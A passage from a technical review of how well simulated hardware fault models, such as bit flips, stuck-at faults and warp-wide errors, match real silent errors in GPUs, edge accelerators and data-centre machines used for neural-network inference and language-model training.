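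The error pattern also depends on the inputs. Random numbers and test patterns exercise circuits more evenly than real activations, which have many zeros and a limited range. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that bits that never change in normal use can hide a fault completely. A real network might therefore produce a different distribution of flipped bits than random numbers or test patterns do, even on the same chip.

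On a GPU with only two multiprocessors that share the work equally, a fault that ruins all the work of one corrupts half the output. With 100 multiprocessors, the same fault would corrupt about 1%. The researchers also placed faults only inside the multiprocessors, so the results do not cover defects in the shared cache, the on-chip network or the memory controllers.

### The dispute over stuck-at faults

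Tung and colleagues used only single stuck-at faults. They defend this choice by arguing that most other local defects reach the output by the same paths. That argument relies on the idea that the error pattern depends mainly on how the logic is connected.

The argument is more convincing for the location of errors than for their bit positions. Two threads share a circuit whatever kind of fault it has, but a delay fault matters only when a signal arrives too late, so it affects the longest paths first. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) modelled timing errors in a systolic array with 8-bit multipliers and 24-bit accumulators at reduced voltage. Most errors fell in the higher bits, which have to wait for carries from the lower ones, and this is the opposite of the trend in the GPU study. The comparison is indirect because the two designs differ and because low voltage slows a whole chip,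 while a defect may slow one wire. It still gives good reason to doubt that the GPU's bit distribution applies to delay faults. Tung and colleagues did not repeat any of their simulations with another fault model, which would have tested their argument directly.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate". For defects that do not depend on timing, they cite an estimate that the fault models behind factory tests cannot explain more than 90% of the tests' detections, so the tests mostly find such defective chips by luck. This is strong evidence that the models describe the defects poorly, but it does not show whether real defects and modelled faults produce similar errors in memory.

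Mitra and colleagues argue that engineers need a model that is accurate at the logic level to trace a manufacturing defect's effects up through a chip to errors in software, and that no such model exists yet. By contrast, they say, researchers have validated fault models for radiation-induced bit flips in flip-flops through experiments on real hardware.

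## Testing the fault models against neutron beams

For transient faults, researchers can compare a fault model with the behaviour of a working chip in a neutron beam. The neutrons strike the whole chip, including schedulers, queues and other circuits that software tools cannot reach, so the errors occur in realistic proportions. But the experimenter sees only wrong outputs, crashes and hangs. They can't tell from a wrong output whether the neutron hit a multiplier or a scheduler, and they can't detect masked faults at all. A beam test can therefore show how often a chip fails and what its wrong outputs look like, but not what share of all faults does harm.

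### From beam counts to natural failure rates

Experimenters divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre. The result is an area called the cross-section. About 13 neutrons per square centimetre arrive each hour at sea level, so

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10^9

*High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (Luiz Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's Coral, a small accelerator for cameras and household devices. When the Coral ran ResNet-50, its cross-section for silent errors was about 19 × 10^−9 cm², which works out to about 250 FIT, though the paper reports 270.

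This scaling works only if at most one neutron disturbs each run, as in nature. Fernandes dos Santos, Sastry Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, kept the error rate in their GPU tests below one per 1,000 runs. They also explain that a program's running time does not affect its FIT rate, because a run that takes twice as long has twice as many errors but also receives twice as many neutrons. Doing twice as many operations in parallel raises the rate, because more circuits are in use at once.

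Their beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so one hour in it corresponds to about 110,000 years at sea level. This is close to the maximum acceleration at ChipIR, a British facility where researchers did many of these tests. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) gives that maximum as a factor of 10^9.

The neutrons in the beam must also have the right energies, and ChipIR imitates the spectrum of fast neutrons in the atmosphere. Slow (thermal) neutrons can also cause errors, but for two object detectors on the Coral chip, the cross-section was about 25 times smaller for thermal neutrons than for fast ones. Luiz Rech Junior and colleagues do not convert that figure into a failure rate, because the number of thermal neutrons in the natural environment depends on the chip's surroundings.

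### Error shapes in matrix multiplication

In 2022, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed two NVIDIA GPUs to neutron beams in Britain and the United States. On the older Tesla K40, of the Kepler generation, they ran the classifier ResNet and the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN. On the Tesla V100, of the Volta generation, they ran YOLOv3 in FP16 and FP32. They also ran plain matrix multiplications on both, because these account for 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks. They sorted the wrong results by the position of the corrupted values:

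| Shape | Corrupted values in the output matrix | Where such errors can start |
|---|---|---|
| Single | one | memory cells, arithmetic units |
| Line | several in one row or column | registers and caches |
| Square | four or more, in a rectangle | scheduling and synchronisation of threads |
| Random | several, with no clear pattern | not identified |

In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one value. Square errors are potentially the worst for a neural network. They can occur when a fault sends a thread to the wrong multiprocessor, or when some threads fail to wait for the others. Each multiprocessor computes one tile of the output, so much of that tile may be wrong. With ECC on, FP32 multiplications on both GPUs produced mainly square and single errors.

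The shapes also depended on which circuits did the arithmetic. On the V100, single errors made up a larger share of the total with tensor cores than with ordinary arithmetic units. Using tensor cores lowered the rate of silent errors in FP16 but raised it by about 20% in FP32, where the chip first has to convert the inputs to FP16.

### Why error correction leaves critical errors

ECC changes the mix of errors because it protects only memory. A flipped bit in a register or cache usually produces a single or line error, which a network often tolerates. ECC removes most of these errors. Square errors come mostly from the scheduler and other unprotected logic, so they remain and make up a larger share of the total.

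Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues saw this in the share of silent errors that changed a detection. For YOLOv1 on the K40, critical errors made up 8% of silent errors with ECC off and 61% with it on. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25%. On the V100, which they tested only with ECC on, it was 21% for YOLOv3 in FP16 and 27% in FP32. (The main memory of the V100 sits too close to the processor to keep it out of the beam, so it needed the protection.)

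The published totals do not quite fit this explanation. According to the paper, ECC lowered the silent error rate of YOLOv1 by 21%. Without ECC, 8% of silent errors were critical; with it, 61% were. For every 100 silent errors without ECC, 79 would then remain with it, 48 of them critical, so ECC would have made critical errors six times as common. If the rate instead fell *to* 21% of its former level, about 13 critical errors would remain. The same reading gives about 3 instead of 5 for Faster R-CNN. These figures would fit much better with the idea that ECC removes harmless errors and leaves the critical ones roughly unchanged.

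ECC can also turn silent errors into crashes, because it stops the program when it detects two flipped bits in a word. For the three networks on the K40, crashes and hangs became up to 30% more frequent with ECC on. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration.

### From RTL patterns to instruction-level models

To imitate these errors in software, the researchers used their 2021 RTL simulations of a GPU. In those simulations, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected more than 1.5 million transient faults into the old G80 design while it ran 12 common instructions and a small matrix multiplication. They left out the memories because they assumed that ECC protects them.

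The number of threads that a fault corrupted depended strongly on where the fault was. Of the 32 threads in a warp, a silent error affected on average 1 if the fault was in an ordinary arithmetic unit, 8 if it was in the units that compute functions such as sines, 18 if it was in the pipeline registers and 28 if it was in the scheduler. In multiplications of 8×8 tiles, 54.6% of the silent errors from the scheduler corrupted all or nearly all of the tile, while 45.4% of those from the pipeline corrupted one row.

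For the 2022 comparison, the researchers used the instruction-level tool NVBitFI, which already offered single bit flips and single random values. They added two warp-wide models based on the RTL results, which gave them four models in total:

- **Single bit flip:** one bit changes in the result of one instruction.
- **Random value:** a random number replaces the result of one instruction.
- **Warp random value:** random numbers replace the results of an instruction in all 32 threads of a warp.
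- **Warp zero value:** zeros replace those 32 results.

In matrix multiplications on the V100, a single bit flip always corrupted exactly one output. The warp-wide models produced square errors in 95% to 99% of cases with ordinary arithmetic, and in 69% (FP32) or 95% (FP16) with tensor cores. Unlike single bit flips, the warp-wide models can therefore produce the wide errors seen in the beam.

The RTL study gives independent evidence that the number of wrong values matters. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected the corrupted tiles into two networks, LeNet's classification changed in 20% of cases and YOLOv3's detections changed critically in 15%. Neither single bit flips nor realistic errors in a single thread ever changed LeNet's classification.

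### Comparing the mixture with the beam

For YOLOv3, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected 2,000 faults of each model in each number format and combined the results.

| Source of the errors | Critical, FP16 | Critical, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Warp random value | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mixture of all four models | about 24% | about 27% |
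| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The approximate figures follow from ratios in the paper. The mixture's critical share was 3.53 times that of single flips in FP16 and 8.66 times in FP32, and was close to the share measured in the beam. The factor is larger in FP32 mainly because most single flips there hit low bits of the mantissa and so do less harm. Zeros across a warp were also fairly harmless, causing silent errors of any kind in only 13.7% of FP16 injections and 4.0% of FP32 injections.

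The researchers conclude that single flips at the software level are unrealistic for neural networks on GPUs and can underestimate how severe the errors are. The error shapes strongly support this conclusion, but the close numerical match is weaker evidence.

The choice of images may have raised the share of critical errors in the injections relative to the beam experiment, whose share covers all the images. Testing every image from the beam experiment would have taken too long, so the researchers injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed images that had already suffered critical errors in the beam. Some of these images probably failed by chance, but others may have been unusually sensitive, for instance because they contained several hard-to-detect pedestrians. This affects the comparison between fault models less, because the researchers tested all the models on the selected images.

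The mixture is also not weighted by how often each type of fault physically occurs, which the beam cannot measure. Each model got the same number of runs, so half of all the injections used random values. If 70% of the FP32 injections had been single flips, with 10% for each of the other models, the critical share would have been only about 11%. A different mix could therefore have given a result far from the beam's.

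The beam and injection percentages may have different denominators. The beam percentages are shares of silent errors, because nobody can count the neutron strikes that the chip masked. The paper does not state the denominator for the injections, but its numbers fit better if they are shares of all injected faults. In that case, the two random-value models alone produced critical errors in about 18% of FP16 injections and 22% of FP32 injections, while the whole mixture produced silent errors of any kind in only 27.6% and 25.7%. At least two thirds of the mixture's silent errors would then have been critical in FP16, and more than four fifths in FP32, compared with about a quarter in the beam. The mixture would therefore have made far too large a share of silent errors critical.

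The RTL study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues gives another reason to suspect this. Wrong results usually stayed fairly close to the correct ones, and fewer than 0.05% were off by a factor of more than 100. If a tool replaces an FP32 value near 1 with 32 random bits, the error exceeds that size nearly half the time. Scheduler faults mostly caused silent errors by switching off active threads or switching on idle ones. A switched-off thread leaves its result missing or out of date, which may resemble the mild zero model more than the random one. The permanent control faults that Tung and colleagues simulated also produced mostly zeros.

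The researchers acknowledge that NVBitFI cannot inject faults into some hardware, such as memory buffers, and the G80 design behind the warp-wide models has no tensor cores. The beam comparison covers only one network on one GPU.

### Failure rates and crashes

A fault model may produce the right kind of error and still give the wrong failure rate. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, the researchers tested whether single flips can predict how often a GPU fails. They first put a GPU in the beam while it repeated one instruction, such as an addition, and measured a FIT rate for each type. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) had also used beam tests of single instruction types. They then injected single bit flips into complete programs to find the AVF of each instruction. The predicted rate is

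FIT = Σ use × AVF × FIT(instruction)

where the sum runs over the instruction types and "use" reflects how many of these instructions the GPU executes at once. When ECC is off, the formula has a similar term for memory.

Of 38 predictions of the silent error rate, most were within a factor of five of the rate measured in the beam, and 25 were too low. The predictions were better on average with ECC off, when flipped memory bits cause most of the errors. This agrees with the view that single bit flips are a good model of memory faults, since only about 2% of upsets in the register file affected more than one bit of a word. With ECC on, the measured rates on the V100 averaged about ten times the predictions.

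The predictions for neural networks could be far off in either direction. On the K40 with ECC off, the measured rate was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 but a seventh of it for the related YOLOv3. A prediction within a factor of five is useful for a rough safety estimate, but it is not precise enough for choosing between two similar networks. The method also depends on beam measurements of every important instruction, so it does not show that software injection alone can predict a failure rate.

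The predicted crash rates were far too low. On the K40, measured rates were on average 120 times the predicted ones with ECC off and 629 times with it on. On the V100, they were 60 times the predicted ones with ECC off and 46,700 times with it on. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to faults in hardware that instructions cannot reach, such as the scheduler and the circuits that synchronise the GPU with its host computer. An instruction-level tool does produce some crashes, for example by corrupting an address, but their number is a poor guide to how often a real GPU would crash.

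### Google's Coral chips

The Coral chip gave much milder errors in the beam. It computes with 8-bit integers on a systolic array, and its input buffers have no ECC. Luiz Rech Junior and colleagues found that 52% to 74% of its wrong convolution results had a single corrupted value, depending on the size and type of the convolution. They attribute the contrast with GPUs to the number of instructions each chip needs for a matrix multiplication. A GPU needs a sequence of instructions, which gives an error more opportunities to spread, while the Coral chip uses one.

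In 91% of silent errors, the wrong value differed from the correct one by exactly 1. The other differences were powers of two, as a single bit flip would produce. But a tool that flips a random bit of an 8-bit value changes it by 1 only one time in eight, so it would greatly exaggerate the size of these errors. The paper does not explain why most differences were 1. Perhaps many faults slightly change a wide partial sum, and rounding reduces the difference to one step of the output.

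Few of these silent errors were critical, from 0.06% for the classifier Inception V4 to 4.73% for the object detector MobileDet. MobileDet's silent error rate of roughly 700 FIT still includes more than 30 FIT of critical errors, above the limit of 10 FIT for the chipset of a self-driving car. For ResNet-50, the critical rate would be only about 0.3 FIT. Whether a network meets the limit therefore depends on both its silent error rate and the share of those errors that are critical.

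In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) built a fault model from errors they recorded in the beam. Vision transformers turn patches of an image into lists of numbers, a step called patch embedding, then process them in a series of layers. The Coral chip does not expose the results between layers, so the researchers ran each part of the network separately in the beam, recorded its wrong outputs and later inserted these into the full network. This avoids guessing the shape and size of the errors, but it does not reveal which circuit a neutron hit.

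The layers with the attention mechanism, which relates the patches to one another, had the highest rate of silent errors, but these rarely changed the classification. Errors in patch embedding changed it in about 15% of cases for a smaller transformer and 20% for a larger one. Coelho and colleagues suggest repeating this step as a check, because it needs far less computation than the rest of the network. Their tests lasted 266 hours, equal to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper's figure of 258 billion years appears to be in hours.)

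Physical tests can also reveal effects that last beyond one run. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) reports four kinds of outcome after a physical disturbance to that device, another small accelerator: no measured change in accuracy, a small silent loss, a large loss that lasted until someone reloaded the network, and a hang that required switching the device off and on. The lasting loss is consistent with corrupted data in memory, and a tool that restores the correct values after each inference would miss it. The disturbance did not come from a neutron beam, and the researchers warn that their results do not predict natural error rates.

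### Bit flips in language models

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) also applied instruction-level injection to language models, using an extended version of NVBitFI on an NVIDIA A100. It tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Each fault flipped one bit in a register that an instruction was about to read.

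With one flip per run, an average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced at least one wrong token, and most of these were crashes. More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, usually an invalid memory address or register. Of the silent errors the researchers traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses that moved data to or from the wrong place.

Silent errors depended strongly on which bit was flipped. Flips in the low bits caused them in less than 1% of runs, while flips in the highest exponent bit of an FP32 number caused them in up to 24%. Crashes depended much less on bit position, because many registers hold addresses or counters, where even a low bit can be important.

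The researchers also injected up to eight flips in one run, and the average share of failed runs rose to 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight flips would cause one in about 86% of runs, so the flips seem to have acted almost independently. A scheduler fault would behave differently, since it can corrupt many related values at once.

Chai and colleagues did not check their fault model against a neutron beam or an RTL simulation. They cite the 2021 RTL study of GPUs but inject only bit flips, not its warp-wide patterns. Their silent error rates may therefore be too low for faults in shared control circuits. Their crash rates are also uncertain, because instruction-level tools predicted crashes badly on the K40 and V100.

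The comparison between parts of a language model is probably more reliable, because it counts only faults that had already changed a part's output. Errors in the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, were the most likely to change the generated text, and more than 18% of them did so in the smaller Qwen3 model. For errors in the normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, the rate was generally below 2%. These percentages still come from single flips, and an error across a whole warp would corrupt more of a layer's output.

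## Faulty processors in data centres and in model training

Neutron beams can test models of transient faults, but not models of manufacturing defects or wear. Physical evidence about defects and wear comes mostly from companies with so many processors that they regularly find one that miscalculates without reporting an error.

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described such processors at Google in *Cores that don't count*. They called the faulty cores (independent processing units of a CPU) "mercurial" because they usually worked but occasionally gave wrong results. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines and blamed minor manufacturing defects. Meta published a similar report in the same year, after a faulty machine sometimes calculated the size of a file as zero and a database lost files. Meta (2025) later put the rate of silent corruption at about one fault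 per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Neither figure has a stated time period, so they can't be converted into FIT rates.

### Alibaba's million processors

The first precise figures came from Alibaba Cloud. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, ran 633 test programs on more than a million CPUs over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently miscalculated. About 90% of the faulty CPUs failed tests before entering service. The rest passed the early tests and failed later ones, some after several rounds of regular testing. The fault rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 across CPU designs and was no lower for newer ones. The tests missed some faulty CPUs that the company found in other ways, so the true rate may be higher.

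The researchers studied 27 of the faulty CPUs in detail. In about half of them, only one core was defective. Nineteen CPUs made arithmetic errors, and the other eight failed to keep data consistent between threads, so one thread could read an out-of-date copy of data that another had changed. Flipping a bit in a tensor is a poor model of these consistency failures, because the out-of-date value may differ from the current one in any number of bits.

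The arithmetic errors tended to recur in the same bit positions. For each combination of CPU and test program, Wang and colleagues recorded which bits were wrong and called a set of positions a pattern if it accounted for more than 5% of the errors. Among errors that matched a pattern, 72% to 98% had a single flipped bit, depending on the number format. Tung and colleagues contrast this range with their gate-level GPU simulations, where at most 40% of errors had a single flipped bit, but the two figures measure different things. If a defect flips many bits in constantly changing combinations, each combination may be too rare to count as a pattern, and the Alibaba figure then excludes those errors. Single-bit errors may therefore make up a smaller share of all errors on these CPUs.

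Both studies found that defects rarely change the exponent of a floating-point number. On the Alibaba CPUs, about 80% of the wrong FP32 results were within 5% of the correct value, and 99.9% of the wrong 64-bit results were within 0.02%. Errors in 32-bit integers were more serious, and 40% of them were larger than the correct value.

### Defects that depend on operating conditions

Unlike particle strikes, the defects in Alibaba's CPUs stayed in one place, but their effects appeared and disappeared as operating conditions changed, which does not happen with a simple stuck-at fault. Some test programs failed hundreds of times a minute on a faulty CPU, and others failed once in 100 minutes.

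Temperature explained part of this variation. On six of the 27 CPUs, the number of errors per minute, f, depended on the core temperature T roughly as

log₁₀ f = a + b × T

where a and b differ between CPUs and programs. Each extra degree thus multiplies the error rate by the same factor. One program never failed on a particular CPU below 59°C, even in several days of testing, although 59°C is within the normal range. Another CPU had a defective core that made errors only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling.

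Errors also became more frequent when Wang and colleagues raised the load on a faulty CPU while keeping its temperature almost constant. On one CPU, seven test programs used the same defective instruction, but only two produced errors. Those two used the instruction several orders of magnitude more often than the other five.

A slow connection in the chip could behave like this. Its signal may arrive too late only when heat or a voltage droop delays it further, and the result is wrong only if the calculation depends on that signal. A 2025 paper from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, discusses such causes of silent corruption in AI. Experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies wrote it. The paper attributes silent corruption to subtle timing violations, ageing and marginal defects that escape factory tests, according to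 *Ensuring AI Reliability*, a summary in Semiconductor Engineering by a company that sells on-chip monitoring. AI accelerators are especially exposed because they often run near their power and temperature limits.

A simulation that flips one bit per run leaves out the repeated errors of a faulty processor. A simulated stuck bit ignores temperature and voltage and may cause errors far too often. *LLM-PRISM* comes closer to real faults because its error rate is adjustable, but the rate stays constant throughout a training run.

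### Injecting faults into training

An error can persist in more ways during training than during inference. In each training iteration, a forward pass computes the network's output and its loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which describes how each weight affects the loss, and an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights. An error in any of these steps can carry over into the next iteration.

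He's dissertation includes a study of this problem with engineers at Google, also published in 2023 as *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems*. The team adapted NVDLA for training and assumed that one bit flips in one flip-flop for one cycle. It kept FIdelity's fault models for the datapath and local control. FIdelity counts a flip in global control as a failure, but training might recover from it, so the team worked out what each of the 41,000 global control flip-flops does and described their faults with ten new models. In one model, all 16 outputs computed in a cycle take random values. In others, the outputs go to the wrong memory addresses, or the chip reads zeros instead of its inputs.

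In 40,000 RTL simulations of global-control faults, about 11,000 faults reached the layer's output, and all of these matched the software models. The hardware masked the other 72% or so, close to the three quarters that FIdelity's own validation implied. *Thales* counts every global-control fault as a crash, and this masking rate is further evidence against doing so.

The team then injected more than 2.9 million faults, one per training run, into image classifiers, an object detector, a translation network and a network with a built-in memory. The training ran on eight of Google's TPUs, but the injected errors were those of NVDLA. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on the final accuracy. Most of these runs even ended with slightly higher accuracy than the fault-free run, perhaps because a little noise helps a network to generalise. The remaining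 9.7% to 17.7% went wrong in one of six ways:

| Outcome | Course of the training run | Values seen in the affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate NaN or infinity | invalid numbers in the same or the next iteration | overflow, for example after a flip in a high exponent bit |
| Delayed NaN or infinity | invalid numbers within two iterations | moving variance of about 3 × 10^38 |
| Slow degradation | accuracy falls over 10 to 100 iterations and stays low | gradient history of 4 × 10^9 to 10^19 |
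| Sharp drop with slow degradation | the same, with a sudden drop at the start | gradient history of 3 × 10^8 to 10^19 |
| Sharp degradation | accuracy drops at once and stays low | moving variance of 7 × 10^16 to 10^38 |
| Low test accuracy | accuracy on training data looks normal but falls on new data | moving variance of 7 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^37 |

In the RTL simulations, some runs also hung, and others used only part of the hardware. Changing a tensor cannot reproduce either effect.

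The last five outcomes in the table all require a huge value in a running average that the training program carries from one iteration to the next. The optimiser Adam, for example, keeps an average v of each weight's squared gradients g:

v(t) = β₂ × v(t − 1) + (1 − β₂) × g(t)²

Adam also averages the gradients themselves and divides that average by √v to set the size of each step. A single enormous gradient makes both averages enormous. The weight first moves in a wrong direction, then almost stops changing because the average gradient usually fades faster than v. If v reaches 10^19, it takes about 44,000 iterations to fall to 1 when β₂ is 0.999, and about 437,000 when β₂ is 0.9999. The team calculated that, without faults, the gradient history should almost certainly stay below 85 in all the networks it tested.

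Batch normalisation layers keep a similar moving average of the variance of their inputs. Training doesn't use this average, but the network needs it to process new data. A faulty average can therefore ruin test accuracy while training accuracy looks normal.

A huge running average did not always ruin the run. Some runs recovered, especially if the fault had corrupted only a few values.

### Training on faulty machines

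In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real defects instead of injected ones. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. Each machine had several AI accelerators, and some of the machines had begun to fail only after use in training.

They paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same language model on both. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines gave identical results down to the last bit, and any difference had to come from the hardware. To stop errors from accumulating, they corrected the faulty machine at two different levels:

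- After each attention or feed-forward block, they compared the two machines' results and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones. This shows how often a single block goes wrong.
- In a separate experiment, they let errors build up during an iteration and copied the healthy machine's weights across at the end. This shows how far one iteration's gradient g′ deviates from the correct gradient g. They reported the worst value of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector of all gradient values.

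The machines differed enormously, as these seven show:

| Machine | Share of wrong values, attention blocks, forward pass | Largest average error relative to the correct values | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 times | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 times | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.0016% | 99 times | 3.7% |
| 9 | 0.0011% | 119 times | 1.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 times | 3.7% |
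| 13 | none | none | 0.4% |
| 2 | none | none | 0.2% |

The errors came in bursts separated by long periods without any. Machines 10 and 11 made most of their errors in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts more load on the system. The error sizes are averages over the wrong values only, and a relative error can be huge just because the correct value is close to zero. This may explain the most extreme figure, an average error of about 10^13 times the correct value in the backward pass on machine 9.

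Comparing every block made errors rarer. Machine 14 hardly ever failed under these comparisons, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the researchers intervened only once per step. They attribute the difference to the constant comparisons, which left the accelerators less busy. The block-level figures may therefore underestimate how often these machines fail in normal use.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch without corrections, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. On machine 13, the weights matched exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that an error only has to push training onto a different path, after which the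 shape of the loss function drives the weights apart.

Hardware errors can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on the faulty machines were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and the hardware errors changed no more answers than shuffling the training examples did. But on machine 6, the loss jumped near the end of training on one of the sets, and the finished model's accuracy was 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine.

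Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, used 12 faulty machines to study when the damage becomes serious. With cautious settings, the final loss was at most 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. With a learning rate ten times as high, training failed completely on one machine, and five machines counted as clearly worse. But when training at the same high rate started from a state saved after 2,000 steps on a healthy machine, the loss was at most 0.05% higher, so the early phase seems to be the most vulnerable.

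Whether a defect had any effect also depended on the size of the model. One machine made no errors with a model of width 1,024 but made errors with a model of width 2,048. Another made no errors with the study's standard model, but when it trained the widest model, the gradients grew very large and then became NaN.

### Injected and real errors compared

The training loss can look normal even when the hardware is faulty, both in fault-injection experiments and on machines with real faults. He et al. found that injected faults in the backward pass could ruin a training run without visibly changing the loss. On machine 10 in the study by Ma et al., block outputs and gradients were persistently wrong, yet the loss curve matched that of a healthy machine.

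The injection experiments and the measurements on real machines differ in the size of the errors. In the injections, slow degradation required gradient histories above 10^8, but the worst gradient error on the 15 real machines was 5.1%, far too small to produce such a value. The fault models may partly explain the difference. Faults in local control and in two groups of global control flip-flops caused 56% to 69% of the bad outcomes, although these circuits contain only 9.8% of the flip-flops. The software represents these faults by random values from the whole range of the number format. If every bit pattern is equally likely, about a quarter of random values in bfloat16, the format used for the multiplications, are larger than 10^19 or invalid. Faults in the two highest exponent bits of datapath values caused another 32% to 44% of the bad outcomes. If real defects rarely affect the exponent,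 as the Alibaba and GPU studies suggest, the injections exaggerate how often training fails.

The training settings may also contribute. Pei and colleagues scaled down any gradient longer than 1, as is common for language models. A gradient history above 10^8 could then arise only from an error after the scaling.

The two approaches also differ in how often errors occur. He and colleagues expected at most one hardware failure during the training of a medium-sized network, which is reasonable for particle strikes, but a defective machine can make errors in every step. They argue that their conditions for lasting damage still apply, because any error has to persist across iterations to do harm. One result from the faulty machines fits this argument. When Pei and colleagues raised Adam's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999, which makes v fade more slowly, the largest increase in loss rose from 0.17% to 3.08%,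 and six of the 12 machines became clearly worse. But the higher β₂ also made training less stable on the healthy machine, so the slower fading may not be the cause.

The best support for the fault-injection results comes from data centres. After He's team found slow degradation in its experiments, engineers training large networks saw it too and traced it to hardware that failed intermittently. This confirms that this type of failure happens in practice, but not that it is as common as the injections suggest.

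Newer injection studies use repeated faults. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected intermittent faults into language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They saw NaNs, short jumps in the loss and lasting divergence of the weights, all of which had also occurred on the real machines. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that dense faults made unprotected training diverge.

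### Incidents in large training runs

Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data loss in computer systems, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of this training. Meta attributed six of them, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or about 280 FIT per GPU. Google estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of its language model Gemini every week or two.

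The two rates are similar but not directly comparable. The Llama 3 figure counts only interruptions that Meta traced to silent corruption, so it leaves out any corruption that never stopped the run. The other rate is an estimate for a different system. At Meta's general rate of one faulty device per thousand, a cluster the size of the one used for Llama 3 would contain about 16 faulty GPUs.

Meta's 2025 account describes training as much less robust than the experiments suggest, tolerating only a limited subset of silent errors. A NaN from one accelerator can spread through the whole cluster and halt it. A wrong but finite gradient is harder to notice, because the other machines use it as if it were correct, and the damage may take weeks or months to appear. The OCP paper also warns that training can appear to make progress while corrupted gradients spread. Meta gives no failure percentages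 to compare with those of He's team, and the errors it knows about are probably the more harmful ones.

*SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 study by Zheng, Wang and colleagues of language-model training at ByteDance, reports that hardware faults are often indistinguishable from software problems. Operators usually look for the faulty GPU with small synthetic test programs, but in ByteDance's experience these miss many faults. Machines that fail such tests, like those Ma and colleagues used, may therefore not be typical of all defective hardware.

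### What outsiders cannot check

Google and Meta have published only approximate rates of faulty CPUs, and Wang and colleagues suspect they did so for business reasons. Alibaba gives exact rates but doesn't name the manufacturer or the CPU designs, and its main test programs are not public. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, nobody has validated bounds on the true rate of silent corruption, because errors that leave no trace are hard to count.

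Even the operators know little about the causes. Google's engineers explain in *Cores that don't count* that they can't infer much because they have limited knowledge of the hardware and no access to the chip makers' built-in test circuits. Chip makers have the designs, but NVIDIA's gate-level study doesn't name the GPU it simulated. Outside researchers therefore can't simulate a defect found in a data centre in the same chip's circuits and check whether the simulation produces the same wrong numbers. They also can't repeat the experiments of Ma and colleagues on the same hardware, because the provider lent the machines only temporarily, before their repair and return to service.

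## Whether the choice of fault model changes which protection looks best

Engineers who cannot reproduce a chip's real defects usually choose how to protect a network by testing the candidate protections with simulated faults and keeping the one that preserves the most accuracy. A fault model that gets the failure rate wrong could still be good enough for this choice if it ranks the protections correctly.

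### Three ways to limit activations

Limiting the size of the activations is a software protection that adds little computation. If a flipped high bit produces an enormous number, the network reduces it to the largest value that normally occurs, and the answer often stays correct.

| Protection | Upper limit | Change to the network | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | largest activation seen in a sample of the training data, for each layer | limits after the activation functions and some later layers | no |
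| Swap ReLU6 | 6 everywhere | activation function moved ahead of normalisation | yes |
| Adaptive Clipper | largest activation seen in the training data, for each layer | limit built into the activation functions | yes |

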